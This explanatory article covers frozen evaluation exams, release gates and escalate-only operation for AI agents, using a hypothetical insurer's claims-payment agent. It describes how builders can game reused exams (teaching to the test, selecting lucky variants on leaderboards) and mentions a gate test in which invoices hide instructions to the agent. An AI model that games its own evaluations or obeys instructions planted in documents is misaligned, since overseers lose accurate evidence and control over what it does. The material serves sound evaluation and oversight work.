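# Frozen Evaluation Exams, Release Gates and Escalate-Only Operation for AI Systems

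## What frozen exams, release gates and escalate-only operation are

Frozen exams, release gates and escalate-only operation are three controls an organisation can place on an AI system before it lets the system act without a person's approval. A frozen exam is a set of test cases, with an answer key, scoring code and pass mark, that the organisation fixes before testing and keeps closed to the people who build the system. A release gate is a check that the system must pass, against a criterion fixed in advance, before the next stage of its use begins. In escalate-only operation, the system may read, rank and annotate cases and refer them to people, but it may not approve, refuse, close or execute anything. An organisation can use each control alone, or combine them to decide how much the system may do and to use it more safely while deciding.

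The controls matter most for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that choose their own steps and act through software tools, such as by searching a database or sending a payment instruction. An agent with access to a payment system can transfer money based on a wrong answer that a chatbot's user could have discarded.

### An insurer's claims agent

A hypothetical insurer has an agent that reads 1,000 claims a day. It compares each form and invoice with the customer's policy and works out what the insurer owes. At present, a claims handler makes every decision. The insurer would like the agent to approve payments of up to 500 euros by itself and must decide whether to allow that.

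Insurers already face this choice, and Allianz has made it differently for different products. Its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims in 2025 were processed fully automatically, and that claims go to human experts when the system is uncertain. For food spoiled during power cuts in Australia, Allianz uses seven cooperating agents that check the policy, the weather and signs of fraud and calculate a sum below 500 Australian dollars, but a person makes every payout decision, according to its *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. Both are the company's own accounts, and neither gives an error rate. US state regulators are piloting a tool in 12 states to assess how insurers use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*.

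### Why a good score does not settle the matter

Suppose the agent judges 98% of a set of past claims correctly. At the same rate on live work, it would still misjudge about 20 claims a day, and no one could tell from the percentage alone whether those were small arithmetic errors or payments to fraudsters.

The rate may well not hold for other claims. Builders usually look at the cases that an agent got wrong, change its prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives) and run the test again. After a few rounds the agent handles those claims well, but nobody knows how it handles others. This is called teaching to the test, which means changing a system so that its exam score rises more than its performance on the real task. It can happen without bad faith, and even when the builders never see the answers, because they can choose changes based on the scores alone.

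The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, in a paper on monetary policy for a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. He suggested that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He later called this a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, but it became known as Goodhart's law, usually shortened to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy, 2023) applies it to statistical models that allocate resources such as consumer credit, where people have a reason to manipulate the data the model uses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the law to cover several distinct failures in which a metric helps to improve a system until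 people optimise for it so heavily that going further is useless or harmful.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came to a similar view in the 1970s from his work on social programmes. He argued that the more a decision depends on an indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt that indicator. In one of his cases, private contractors in Texarkana taught disadvantaged pupils for a fee that depended on the pupils' gains in an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to items in the final test, and they replied that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. Campbell still thought such tests could be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but misleading when the score became the aim. The insurer's exam comes under the same kind of pressure as soon as the agent's permission to pay depends on it.

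Even an exam that nobody has tuned on covers only some kinds of failure. *Toward a Science of Intent*, a 2026 paper on delegating work to agents, treats answer accuracy as useful but insufficient for deployment, and adds measures of whether an agent acts within its limits. One is escalation recall, the share of cases requiring escalation in which the system escalated before acting. Suppose 10 claims in a batch of 100 exceed the 500-euro limit. An agent that calculates all 100 sums correctly and then pays all 100 claims has perfect accuracy but an escalation recall of zero. The paper also measures over-escalation, because an agent could achieve perfect recall by referring all 100 claims to a handler, which would save no work.

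During the trial, escalate-only operation lets the agent do useful work on real claims but not send money. If the insurer switched the agent off until the evidence was complete, it would learn nothing about how the agent handles this month's claims. Letting the agent pay claims during the trial would grant the permission that the trial is supposed to justify.

### From exam to decision

The insurer first fixes the exam by selecting settled claims, having experienced handlers agree on the right outcome for each, writing the scoring code and setting the pass mark. It gives the builders a separate development set, which they may study and tune on freely. This division comes from machine learning, where researchers train a model on one part of their data, adjust it on another and hold back a test set until the end. They do this because a model can do well on examples it has already seen without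 having learned anything general. A frozen exam also fixes the scoring code and the pass mark in advance, because anyone who could choose the pass mark after seeing the score could pass any system.

Next the insurer fixes the candidate, which is the exact combination of model, prompts, tools, permissions and settings under test. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise starts from a fixed model, prompt and tools, and calls for repeated runs in a controlled environment. The results then inform a decision to deploy or block the system, or to raise or reduce its autonomy. If the builders replace the model or rewrite the prompt after the exam, the insurer has a new candidate, and the old result applies only to the previous one.

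The candidate must then pass the gates, one of which is the exam. The insurer might add a security test, in which some invoices contain hidden instructions to the agent, and a period in shadow mode, in which the agent works on live claims but nobody acts on its output. Failing a hard gate blocks release regardless of the other results. Staged decisions like these are much older than AI agents. Before a rocket launch, each team reports "go" or "no go", and drug developers test a compound for safety in a few people before running larger trials to see whether it works.

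Two recent proposals for agents give detailed examples of such rules. *ZeroGate* (2026) asks the buyer of an agent system to agree on failure limits and name a person responsible for rollback before a pilot begins, and to keep shadow results separate from enforced ones. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) gives a rule for combining three layers of tests. A release goes ahead if every layer passes all its gates, is blocked if any layer passes fewer than 60% of them, and otherwise goes to a person for review. In the system the paper describes, however, only the first layer works as an automatic gate. The other two produce reports that inform a manual decision, so they cannot stop a release unless somebody acts on them.

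A release gate can pass a system that is not good enough (a false pass) or block one that is (a false stop). How often each error occurs depends on the size of the tests and how the operator combines them.

Finally, the insurer decides whether to widen the agent's authority. Widening it after the agent has met a criterion is called promotion, and narrowing it again is called demotion. Either can apply to only part of the agent's work. *ZeroGate* recommends expanding by one family of actions at a time, so the insurer might let the agent pay for spoiled food and leave theft claims with its handlers. A candidate that fails stays in escalate-only mode, where the builders can keep improving it. In a simple design from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, promotion means removing a rule that forbids certain tools, and demotion means putting the rule back. The software checks each tool call separately,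 so the limit holds even if the model calls a forbidden tool.

### Capability and authority

Removing a rule changes an agent's authority, which is what its permissions allow it to do without a person's approval. It does not change the agent's capability, which is what it is able to do, so the agent is no better at judging claims than before. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives the example of a system that can administer medication. That ability does not authorise it to do so in a clinic, and permission to work unattended in a warehouse does not extend to a care home. The paper also argues that operators should require more evidence at each higher level of autonomy, because a system that acts unobserved for longer can do more harm before anybody intervenes.

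In computer security, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines authority as the scope of resources that a user, agent or service may access and of effects that it may produce, a broader sense than the one used here. The claims agent, for example, may have a payment tool installed and still lack the authority to use it. The paper defines an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands what a user has delegated.

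Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the separation the basis of a scale. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they distinguish five levels by the role that the user has:

1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over at any time.
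3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and does the work.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent cannot continue or needs a signature for a consequential action.
5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request, to show that developers can choose the level. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but it establishes the conceptual point that a very capable agent can work under close direction and a modest one can run alone on a simple task. They also propose that an outside body issue certificates, which would set the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent or its environment could invalidate the certificate, for much the same reason that a change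 to the claims agent makes it a new candidate.

Feng and colleagues use the levels to criticise company safety frameworks that set their risk thresholds by whether a system can complete certain tasks on its own. They argue that if an agent at the fourth level needs only a simple approval to do what an agent at the fifth does alone, the two pose similar risks. They list as an open question how developers can keep approvers from approving actions without real attention. One handler who had to approve all 1,000 claims in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each.

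An agent's authority can also change when the agent itself has not. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that its owner evaluated in normal markets. A severe disruption undermines the assumptions behind that evaluation, so the owner's system limits the agent to smaller positions, requires approval for its trades, or allows it only to make recommendations. A flood that fills the insurer's queue with claims unlike any in the exam would be a similar reason for demotion. Shajari tested the mechanism in software with a simulated broker. The test shows that such a rule can work as programmed in one setting, but it is little evidence of how much harm the rule would prevent.

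### Four operating modes and their names

For the claims agent, the useful distinctions concern which of its outputs take effect, and when.

| Mode | What the agent may do | What people do | A 300-euro claim for a burst pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Produce outputs on live claims, for the record only | Decide every claim without using those outputs | A handler decides; the insurer later compares the agent's answer |
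| Escalate-only | Read, rank, annotate and refer claims | Make and carry out every decision | The agent flags a missing invoice and refers the claim; a handler decides |
| Approval | Prepare an action | Approve or reject it before it takes effect | The agent prepares the payment; a handler releases it |
| Bounded autonomous | Act alone within fixed limits and refer the rest | Decide referred claims and monitor the agent's work | The agent pays |

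These modes do not match the five user roles one to one. An escalate-only agent may sort 1,000 claims a day without guidance but have no means of moving money. It then has a good deal of autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense. They treat what an agent is able to do as a separate property, agency, which shrinks when the agent has fewer tools. An agent can also work in different modes for different tasks. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes autonomy as a setting that an operator can adjust for each task and tool.

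The lower modes limit what the insurer can learn as well as what the agent can do. *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI*, a guide from GitLab, which sells software-development tools, warns that testing an agent only in recommendation mode gives little information about whether it can safely execute changes. It also advises against granting broad autonomy early and suggests that agents earn it in steps. For the insurer, months of good referrals would be better evidence for moving to approval mode than for jumping to unsupervised payment, where the agent could make new errors, such as paying the same claim twice.

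"Escalate-only" is a descriptive label, not a standard term. An escalate-only agent may do no more than pass on a claim with a note on why it needs attention. Several similar terms describe agents that may propose a decision. GitLab calls its lowest level "recommend", where the agent analyses the situation and recommends an action. In FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, the consultant Gleb Tsipursky uses "advisory" for systems that read approved information and propose outputs while a person remains responsible for acting. Data Science Dojo, a training company, compares "propose-only mode" to an employee's probation, and "suggest" is another common name.

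The word "escalate" also has a narrower technical meaning. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses it for a single interruption, in which the agent sends a decision to a person or a more authorised system, waits, and resumes when the answer arrives. In escalate-only mode, the agent refers a claim to a handler, who decides it and carries out the decision. The agent goes on to the next claim and does not resume work on the one it referred.

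## How an exam is frozen and kept frozen

While the claims agent only refers claims to handlers, the insurer can prepare the exam that will determine whether the agent may pay any of them. The insurer should fix both the cases and the pass mark before seeing how the agent behaves, because otherwise it could pick cases that the agent handles well.

### The cases, the key and the pass mark

The insurer draws the cases at random from recently settled claims, so the exam resembles the work the agent will do. If the builders picked the cases, they would tend to pick problems they had already thought about.

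A purely random draw, however, contains few of the dangerous cases. If 1 claim in 100 is fraudulent, a sample of 500 would include about five frauds, and an agent that paid all five but judged everything else correctly would score 99%. The insurer therefore stratifies the exam by sorting claims into groups by risk, drawing a set number from each group and giving each group its own pass mark. If 100 of the 500 claims are fraudulent, the insurer can tell an agent that catches 60% of frauds from one that catches 90%. To estimate the error rate on ordinary work, it must weight each group by its real share of claims, because otherwise fraud would make up 20% of the score instead of 1%.

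To write the answer key, two experienced handlers judge each claim separately, without seeing the agent's answer, and a third settles disagreements. Copying the original decisions instead would also copy the original handlers' mistakes. Errors in a key can hide large differences between systems. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a corrected version of GSM8k, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Two language models had made the same number of errors on the original set, but one made eight times as many as the other on the corrected set.

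The insurer has to decide how the scoring code handles unclear cases, such as an answer of 299.50 euros when the answer key lists 300, or a claim on which the agent runs out of time. It also sets the pass mark at this point, based on what wrong payments would cost.

The evaluation team then closes the exam to the system's builders and records who opens it. *Where Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve* (2026), a paper on locating objects in images, withdrew a claim that a "firewall" protected its test data. Its 2,000 test rows came from a file of predictions that the researchers had already scored, and they had used the full test set in analyses that influenced later choices. The paper now recommends an access ledger that records who used the data, for what purpose, which part they used, whether they could see the answers and which decisions the data influenced.

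The agent must not have access to the exam either. If it can search the insurer's archive during the test, it can look up what the insurer paid on each claim and score perfectly without assessing any of them.

### How a fingerprint proves that nobody changed the exam

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, or to calculate an unknown file from its hash. The insurer can therefore publish the hash of its exam and keep the exam itself secret. After the test, it gives the file to an auditor, who computes the hash again. If the result matches the published hash, the auditor has the same file that the insurer hashed at the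 start.

A plain hash does not hide content that people can guess. If the insurer hashed a file containing only the pass mark, a builder could hash every number from 1 to 100 and see which one matched. The insurer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and keeping that number secret until the release. Cryptographers call the result a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines a commitment as hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the content, and binding, meaning that its maker cannot later pass off different content as the original. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which is about proving who owns a model, also calls for an independent timestamp. Without one, the insurer could change the exam, hash it again and present the new hash as the old one.

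A fingerprint can cover the whole procedure as well as the questions. Before scoring anything, *Know2Guess* (2026), a test of whether language models recognise the limits of their knowledge, hashed the test files, prompts, model settings, grader and the code that combined the scores. It accepted only results files that had a matching dataset hash and covered exactly the frozen questions. When a technical fault affected part of a run, it discarded the partial output and restarted from the first question.

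Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used a similar lock. He asked three language models to work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds, including one in which force is proportional to speed rather than acceleration. The criteria for judging their answers had to be in ordinary language, which is easy to reword after an inconvenient result. So before collecting any data for each world, he put the predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and judging scripts in one file. He wrote the file's hash into its header and tagged that version in git, a system that records every change to a set of files. Software recomputed the hash at each later change and rejected the change if the hash did not match.

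If Zhang found a real flaw after running an experiment, he would, by his own rule, create a new version with its own hash and keep the original for the results obtained under it. He also decided in advance how to handle disputed marking. Two language models judged every answer, and if they disagreed on more than 25% of the answers for any world, a person had to review the disagreements. The lock makes an unannounced edit visible, but the owner of a git repository can still rewrite its history, so the protection is stronger when outsiders hold a copy of the hash.

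No fingerprint can show that the key is right, that the cases are representative or that nobody leaked them.

### One candidate and one run

The insurer fixes the candidate in the same way, by hashing its prompts, tool definitions, permissions and settings. It cannot hash a model that runs on another company's servers, but it can record the version. Zhang's software compared the model identifier returned after every call with the expected one and stopped the run if they differed. Cruz and Aji warn that a provider's promise not to change a hosted model is a procedural safeguard, not a technical guarantee, because the provider might send requests to other components without saying so. They recommend reporting results for hosted models separately from results for models that the examiners run themselves, and repeating a few questions to detect drift.

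The candidate then takes the exam once. This rule keeps developers from testing many variants and publishing only the score of the one they prefer, as providers could on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 counting the vision leaderboard.

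Every score is partly luck, so the highest of several scores tends to overstate how good that system is. Suppose the insurer has 27 variants of its agent, each of which would judge 95% of all claims correctly, and the pass mark on a 500-case exam is 96.5%. Any one variant has about a 6% chance of passing, but if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 27 passes is nearly 80%. The insurer would probably promote an agent that is no better than the other 26 and does not meet the standard.

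Singh and colleagues also tried this on the Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a provider allowed to keep the better score still benefits from the noise.

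The size of the benefit is less certain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena objected that such simulated gains depend on an arbitrary choice of how widely the variants' scores spread. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several members of Singh's team worked for Cohere, which competes on it. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), providers may still test several variants, but the score of a model tested before release remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

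New votes are a reasonable remedy for a leaderboard that collects them continuously. The insurer's exam has a fixed set of cases, so no new data will correct a lucky pass. The insurer's builders should compare variants on the development set and submit only one to the exam. If it fails, the insurer can limit what they learn from the exam for the next attempt by telling them only that it failed.

### A protocol for sealed exams

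Cruz and Aji combine these precautions in a proposed competition for language models, based on the international olympiads for school pupils. The organisers publish a syllabus in advance, with the input and output formats, the limits on time and tool use, and the scoring policy. They keep the tasks secret, including what type of task will appear. People who write tasks may not enter models in the same round, and separate teams choose the tasks, run the tests and write the report.

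Participants commit their submissions before the organisers reveal any task. The organisers then run every submission through one harness, the software that presents the tasks, enforces the limits and records the answers. Without a common harness, each team could choose the prompt format or number of attempts that suited its own model.

The protocol also includes a retry rule, which would typically allow a single retry, and only after a temporary infrastructure fault. For models whose answers vary from run to run, the organisers fix the number of runs and how the results are combined. If they discover a scoring bug, they disclose it, correct the code and rerun all submissions. Rerunning only the submissions from submitters who complained would help those submitters and leave undeserved passes in place.

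After publishing the results, the organisers release the tasks, scoring code and harness; in the suggested pilot, they do this within two to four weeks. Outsiders can then look for mistakes that secrecy concealed. For example, *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), which was released in full, includes a replay script that lets readers recompute all 1,642 scores. The paper also discloses two hidden checks that its task specifications did not justify, and gives the results counted both ways.

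Cruz and Aji have not run their competition, so there is no evidence yet on how well the whole protocol works. They acknowledge that a handful of tasks may not represent a model's abilities and that sealing cannot rule out overlap with training data. The insurer would also need to change the protocol in two ways. Its builders should know what type of task to expect, since the agent has only one job. The insurer would also have to show its customers' claims to an auditor or regulator under confidentiality, since it cannot publish them.

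### Drawing the exam after the candidate is final

An examiner can go further and choose the cases only once the candidate can no longer change. Vatsa and Eiers did this (*Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, 2026) with what they call Bellman language models, in which a program called a controller makes an agent's routine decisions from a policy calculated in advance and the language model handles the rest. They tested these systems mainly on simulated telephone support, using a benchmark of 2,285 tasks. Before building any controller, they set aside 495 tasks for testing and another 501 with types of fault that the training tasks did not contain.

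The builders froze each controller and recorded a hash of its code. They then selected the test tasks using a number from the public randomness beacon of NIST, the US standards institute. Within a minute of the draw, before they had any results, they posted the hash, the selected tasks and the analysis plan in a public repository. Nobody can predict the beacon's next number, so if it is drawn after the freeze, the builders cannot have fitted the controller to the particular tasks it selects. If they also fix in advance which number they will use, they cannot keep drawing until they get an easy set.

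This guarantee depends on timing, and Vatsa and Eiers report that they did not always get the timing right. For the first of their three main controllers, the random number was 47 seconds older than the hash. For the second, it was 3 seconds older, so they drew the tasks again with a later number before running any test. For the third, they used the first number published at least 60 seconds after the freeze. They also had not registered a retry rule for the first test, in which they reran 84 of one comparison system's 114 conversations after infrastructure errors. Those conversations had produced no outcome, so the reruns may well be harmless, but a rule written beforehand would have removed the doubt.

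When a test exposed a flaw, they put the correction into a new controller, tested it on newly drawn tasks and left the earlier result unchanged. Paired with Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, the three successive controllers solved 94, 102 and 109 of 114 tasks. If they had reused the same tasks, part of the rise could have come from fitting the controllers to those tasks.

The new draws made the results harder to compare because the reserve ran out of some types of task. The first controller's test included the reserve's last 34 mobile-data tasks, and the later two tests contained only picture-messaging tasks. Without a controller, Qwen solved 52 tasks in the first set and 31 and 33 in the others. The rise from 94 to 109 is therefore not a reliable measure of improvement. Running the same system on every new exam, as Vatsa and Eiers did with Qwen, at least shows when the exam has become harder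 or easier for that system.

### When the exam goes out of date

A frozen exam goes out of date as an insurer's business changes. An exam from January contains no claims under policy terms introduced in June and no examples of a fraud that criminals invented in between. Its answer key can also become wrong. If the insurer raises the excess, the part of a loss that the customer pays, from 100 to 150 euros, an agent that applies the new terms correctly will fail the old cases. Once every candidate model scores 99%, the exam no longer helps the insurer choose between them. Cases may also leak into training data. These are good reasons to replace an exam between decisions, but not to edit it while a decision is being made.

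One way to keep an exam frozen is to issue it in numbered rounds. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that make payments, labels each scenario with its round. No round changes after publication, and the paper gives the round for every figure it reports. The current scenarios and answers are public, so the paper treats them as a development set. For a later round, its researchers plan to publish only the inputs and announce the dates of the testing period.

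Other benchmarks refresh their questions continuously. LiveBench draws its questions from recent sources, and Dynabench has people write them while interacting with a model. Cruz and Aji note that refreshing the questions reduces contamination but still lets participants change their submissions and settings.

Drawing a new sealed set of questions for each decision makes it harder for builders to tune a system to the exam. This takes little effort if a computer can produce both the questions and the answers. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, generates its 1,200 test items from a secret key and publishes a hash of the items' parameters. If the items leak, a new key can produce another set. But the new items would come from the same generators, so a system that had learned the generators' patterns would keep its advantage.

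Real claims need human judgement. If two handlers each spent 15 minutes on every claim, a new 500-case exam would take 250 hours of their time. The insurer could reduce this to 150 hours by keeping a stable core of 200 cases and replacing the other 300. The core would let it compare this year's agent with last year's. If scores rose on the core but not on equally difficult new cases, the insurer would have reason to suspect that the builders or the model had learned the core. Researchers made this comparison for GSM8k, using a fresh set called GSM1k.

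| Approach | Comparing results over time | Labelling effort | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sealed exam throughout | Easy at first, but less meaningful as the exam ages or leaks | Lowest | Poor, since publishing the cases would end the exam |
| Numbered versions | Good within a version; between versions, an old system must take the new exam | A full set for each version | Good once the insurer retires a version |
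| Fresh sealed draw for each decision | Weakest, because difficulty and mix can change | Highest, unless software can generate the answers | Good, since outsiders can inspect each set after the decision |
| Stable core with a rotating part | Good on the core while it stays secret | Moderate | Good for retired cases, poor for the core |

A fresh draw is worth the 250 hours when the insurer is deciding whether to let the agent pay claims, because the builders will have tuned the agent for months and a false pass would cost money every day. The core is more useful for frequent checks after promotion, when the insurer mainly wants to know whether an update has made the agent worse. Retired cases can go into the development set once the insurer has corrected any answers that no longer match its policies.

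## Theory: why an exam wears out when it is reused

If the claims agent fails its exam, the insurer will want to let the builders improve it and try again. The insurer could reuse the old exam to avoid spending another 250 hours of handlers' time on a new 500-case one, but each result gives the builders information about those particular 500 claims as well as about the agent. Adaptive reuse means testing successive versions on the same exam when earlier results shaped the later versions. Builders can end up tailoring the agent to those claims this way, even if they see only the scores.

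### One candidate, then many

Suppose first that the builders finish a single candidate before anyone draws the exam. If the n cases are independent random draws and the candidate's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). If an agent that judges 95% of all claims correctly takes an exam of 1,000 cases, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so the score will fall within about 1.4 points of its true accuracy 19 times in 20. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

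Now suppose the builders finish k candidates before the draw. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard bound: the chance that at least one of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). The bound holds whatever the candidates' accuracy, so it is more cautious than the standard error. With 1,000 cases and a 5% risk that at least one score falls outside the margin ε, the margin is 4.3 points for one candidate, 6.4 points for 100 and 8.0 points for 10,000. It grows slowly with k, roughly as √(log k / n), because large errors are exponentially rarer than small ones, so a slightly wider margin covers many more candidates.

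All of this assumes that nobody used the exam to choose the candidates. Once the builders use a score to decide what to submit next, the next candidate depends on the exam's cases. The exam is then no longer an independent sample for judging that candidate, so the bound does not apply.

### How useless changes raise a score

As an extreme case, suppose an agent ignores the content of each claim and decides by a coin toss fixed in advance for each claim number. It will be right on half of all new claims. Its builders submit 200 versions, each with its own coin tosses, to an exam of 1,000 cases and see every score.

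The scores scatter around 50% with a standard error of 1.6 points, and about 100 versions score above 50%. The builders keep those and build a final agent that follows their majority vote. The kept versions average about 51.3% on the exam, purely by luck. Their small advantages add up in the vote, so the final agent scores about 60% on the exam, but it is still right on only about half of new claims.

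| Random versions tested | Average score of the best single version | Average score of the majority vote | Accuracy on new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.6% | 55% | 50% |
| 200 | 54.3% | 60% | 50% |
| 800 | 55.0% | 69% | 50% |

Picking the best of the 800 versions gains little more than picking the best of 50, as the √(log k / n) rule predicts. The vote uses what the builders learned from all the scores, and its false gain grows roughly as √(k/n), doubling each time they test four times as many versions. Blum and Hardt note that the leaderboard error on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, can grow with √k for the same reason.

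Many changes to a prompt do little except alter the agent's answers on borderline claims, so a builder who keeps every change that raised the score will keep some that raised it only by luck. Later experiments show that ordinary reuse often does less harm than the worst case of submitting random answers, but the insurer cannot tell from the score alone which case applies.

Blum and Hardt cite a result that, under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen questions. The two classic remedies, both from 2015, therefore give the builders less information.

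### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that stands between the builders and the exam. The builders have full access to a separate set of cases, which for the insurer would be the development set. For each new version, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates the version's score on the development set and on the exam.
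2. It checks whether the two scores differ by more than a threshold, such as 1 point, to which it has added random noise.
3. If they do not, it returns the development score. The builders could have calculated that themselves, so they learn only that the exam roughly agrees.
4. If they do, it returns the exam score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

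Because of the noise, the probabilities of the algorithm's answers would barely change if the insurer replaced one claim in the exam. Computer scientists call this property differential privacy and developed it to protect people whose records are in a database. In the exam, it prevents the builders from fitting the agent closely to individual cases.

The budget, meaning the number of times the builders may overfit the development set, matters more than the number of questions they ask. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the exam's size, n, as long as the budget grows more slowly than n². But their explicit formula is far too conservative for an insurer. It requires about 55 million cases to guarantee answers within 5 points for 100 questions, with a budget of ten and a 5% risk of error. A much smaller exam may work well in practice, but the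 theorem does not guarantee it.

The Ladder is simpler and adds no noise. Its operator chooses a step size, say 1 point. The leaderboard shows the best score so far and changes only when a new version beats that score by more than one step. It then shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. If the leaderboard shows 95%, a version that scores 95.6% changes nothing, while one that scores 96.4% raises it to 96%. The builders of the coin-tossing agents would learn almost nothing, because few of their versions would raise the displayed score.

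Blum and Hardt prove that this works by counting the possible leaderboard records. With a step of 1 point, the score can rise only about 100 times, however many versions the builders submit. The times and values of these rises fully describe a record, so the number of possible records is limited. For each possible record, the builders' next version is fixed, so the ordinary bound for candidates chosen in advance applies to it. Adding up the risks over all possible records gives an error of order at most (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and no method can do better than order √(log k / n).

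As a trade-off, the Ladder gives an accurate figure only for the best version so far. In a simulated attack by Blum and Hardt, the accuracy of Kaggle's method fell rapidly as submissions increased, while the Ladder's estimates showed only a small bias. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition where little overfitting had occurred, the two methods produced almost the same leaderboard.

### REUSE: telling the builders only the decision

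A release gate does not need to publish a score. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), Sun, Zeng and colleagues present REUSE, a method for AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and test them on one fixed exam. In each round, REUSE compares up to K new versions with the current one and either replaces the current version or keeps it. They call a replacement a promotion, although the new version need not gain any authority. A promotion is false if the new version is not truly better than the old one.

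They identify three sources of false promotions:

- **Selection within a round.** The best of several versions on the exam tends to be a lucky one.
- **Repeated testing.** Over many rounds, it becomes likely that at least one test goes wrong by chance.
- **Adaptive dependence.** Later versions reflect earlier results on the same cases.

Selection and repeated testing would cause errors even if every round used a new exam. Statisticians have long corrected for these errors by making each test stricter as the number of tests grows. The usual corrections assume that the versions do not depend on the exam, so they do not cover adaptive dependence.

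REUSE compares two versions by a paired sign test, which uses only the cases that one version gets right and the other wrong. Suppose two versions of the claims agent differ in this way on 200 of 1,000 cases, with the new version right on 119 and the old one right on 81. If the new version were no better, it would have at most a 50% chance of being the right one in each of the 200 cases. The test therefore calculates the chance of getting at least 119 heads in 200 fair coin tosses, which is about 0.4%. A small enough chance counts as evidence of real improvement.

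The builders get decision-only feedback, meaning they learn which version REUSE promoted, if any, but see no scores or failed cases from the exam. They may study the development set as much as they like.

**The error budget.** Decisions still carry information about the exam, and REUSE accounts for it by counting every series of decisions the builders could have received. Suppose they submit one version a round and have had two promotions in the first nine rounds. Those promotions could have fallen in 36 pairs of rounds. Given the builders' methods and development data, each of these 36 histories determines the current version and the new one in round 10. Both versions can be worked out without looking at the exam, so each comparison is an ordinary test of versions fixed in advance. REUSE makes the test strict enough to cover all 36 comparisons at once.

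It starts with a total error allowance α, such as 5%, and gives each comparison in round t, after p promotions, the share

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)],

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p promotion rounds from the earlier ones. The first two factors in the denominator spread the allowance over rounds and promotion counts. The rest divides it among the possible histories and the versions competing in the current round. Half of each share pays for the sign test. The other half pays for a cautious estimate of how large the gain is, which REUSE keeps for auditors and does not show to the builders.

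**The guarantee.** When the shares for all possible comparisons are added up, they come to no more than α. With a 5% allowance, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the whole run is a real improvement. The theorem places no limit on how clever the builders are, but it needs two assumptions:

1. The exam is a random sample that is independent of the starting system, the development data and any randomness in the builders' methods.
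2. The exam influences later versions only through the promotion decisions.

### What the guarantee costs

A strict test misses small improvements. Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest gain that REUSE can detect, √(2d × ln(2/δ) / n), where d is the share of cases on which the two versions differ in outcome. The table applies the formula to 1,000 cases, 20% disagreement, one version per round and a 5% total error allowance.

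| Stage | Error allowance for the comparison | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1.25% | 4.5 points |
| Round 10, no earlier promotions | 0.023% | 6.0 points |
| Round 10, two earlier promotions | 0.0001% | 7.6 points |

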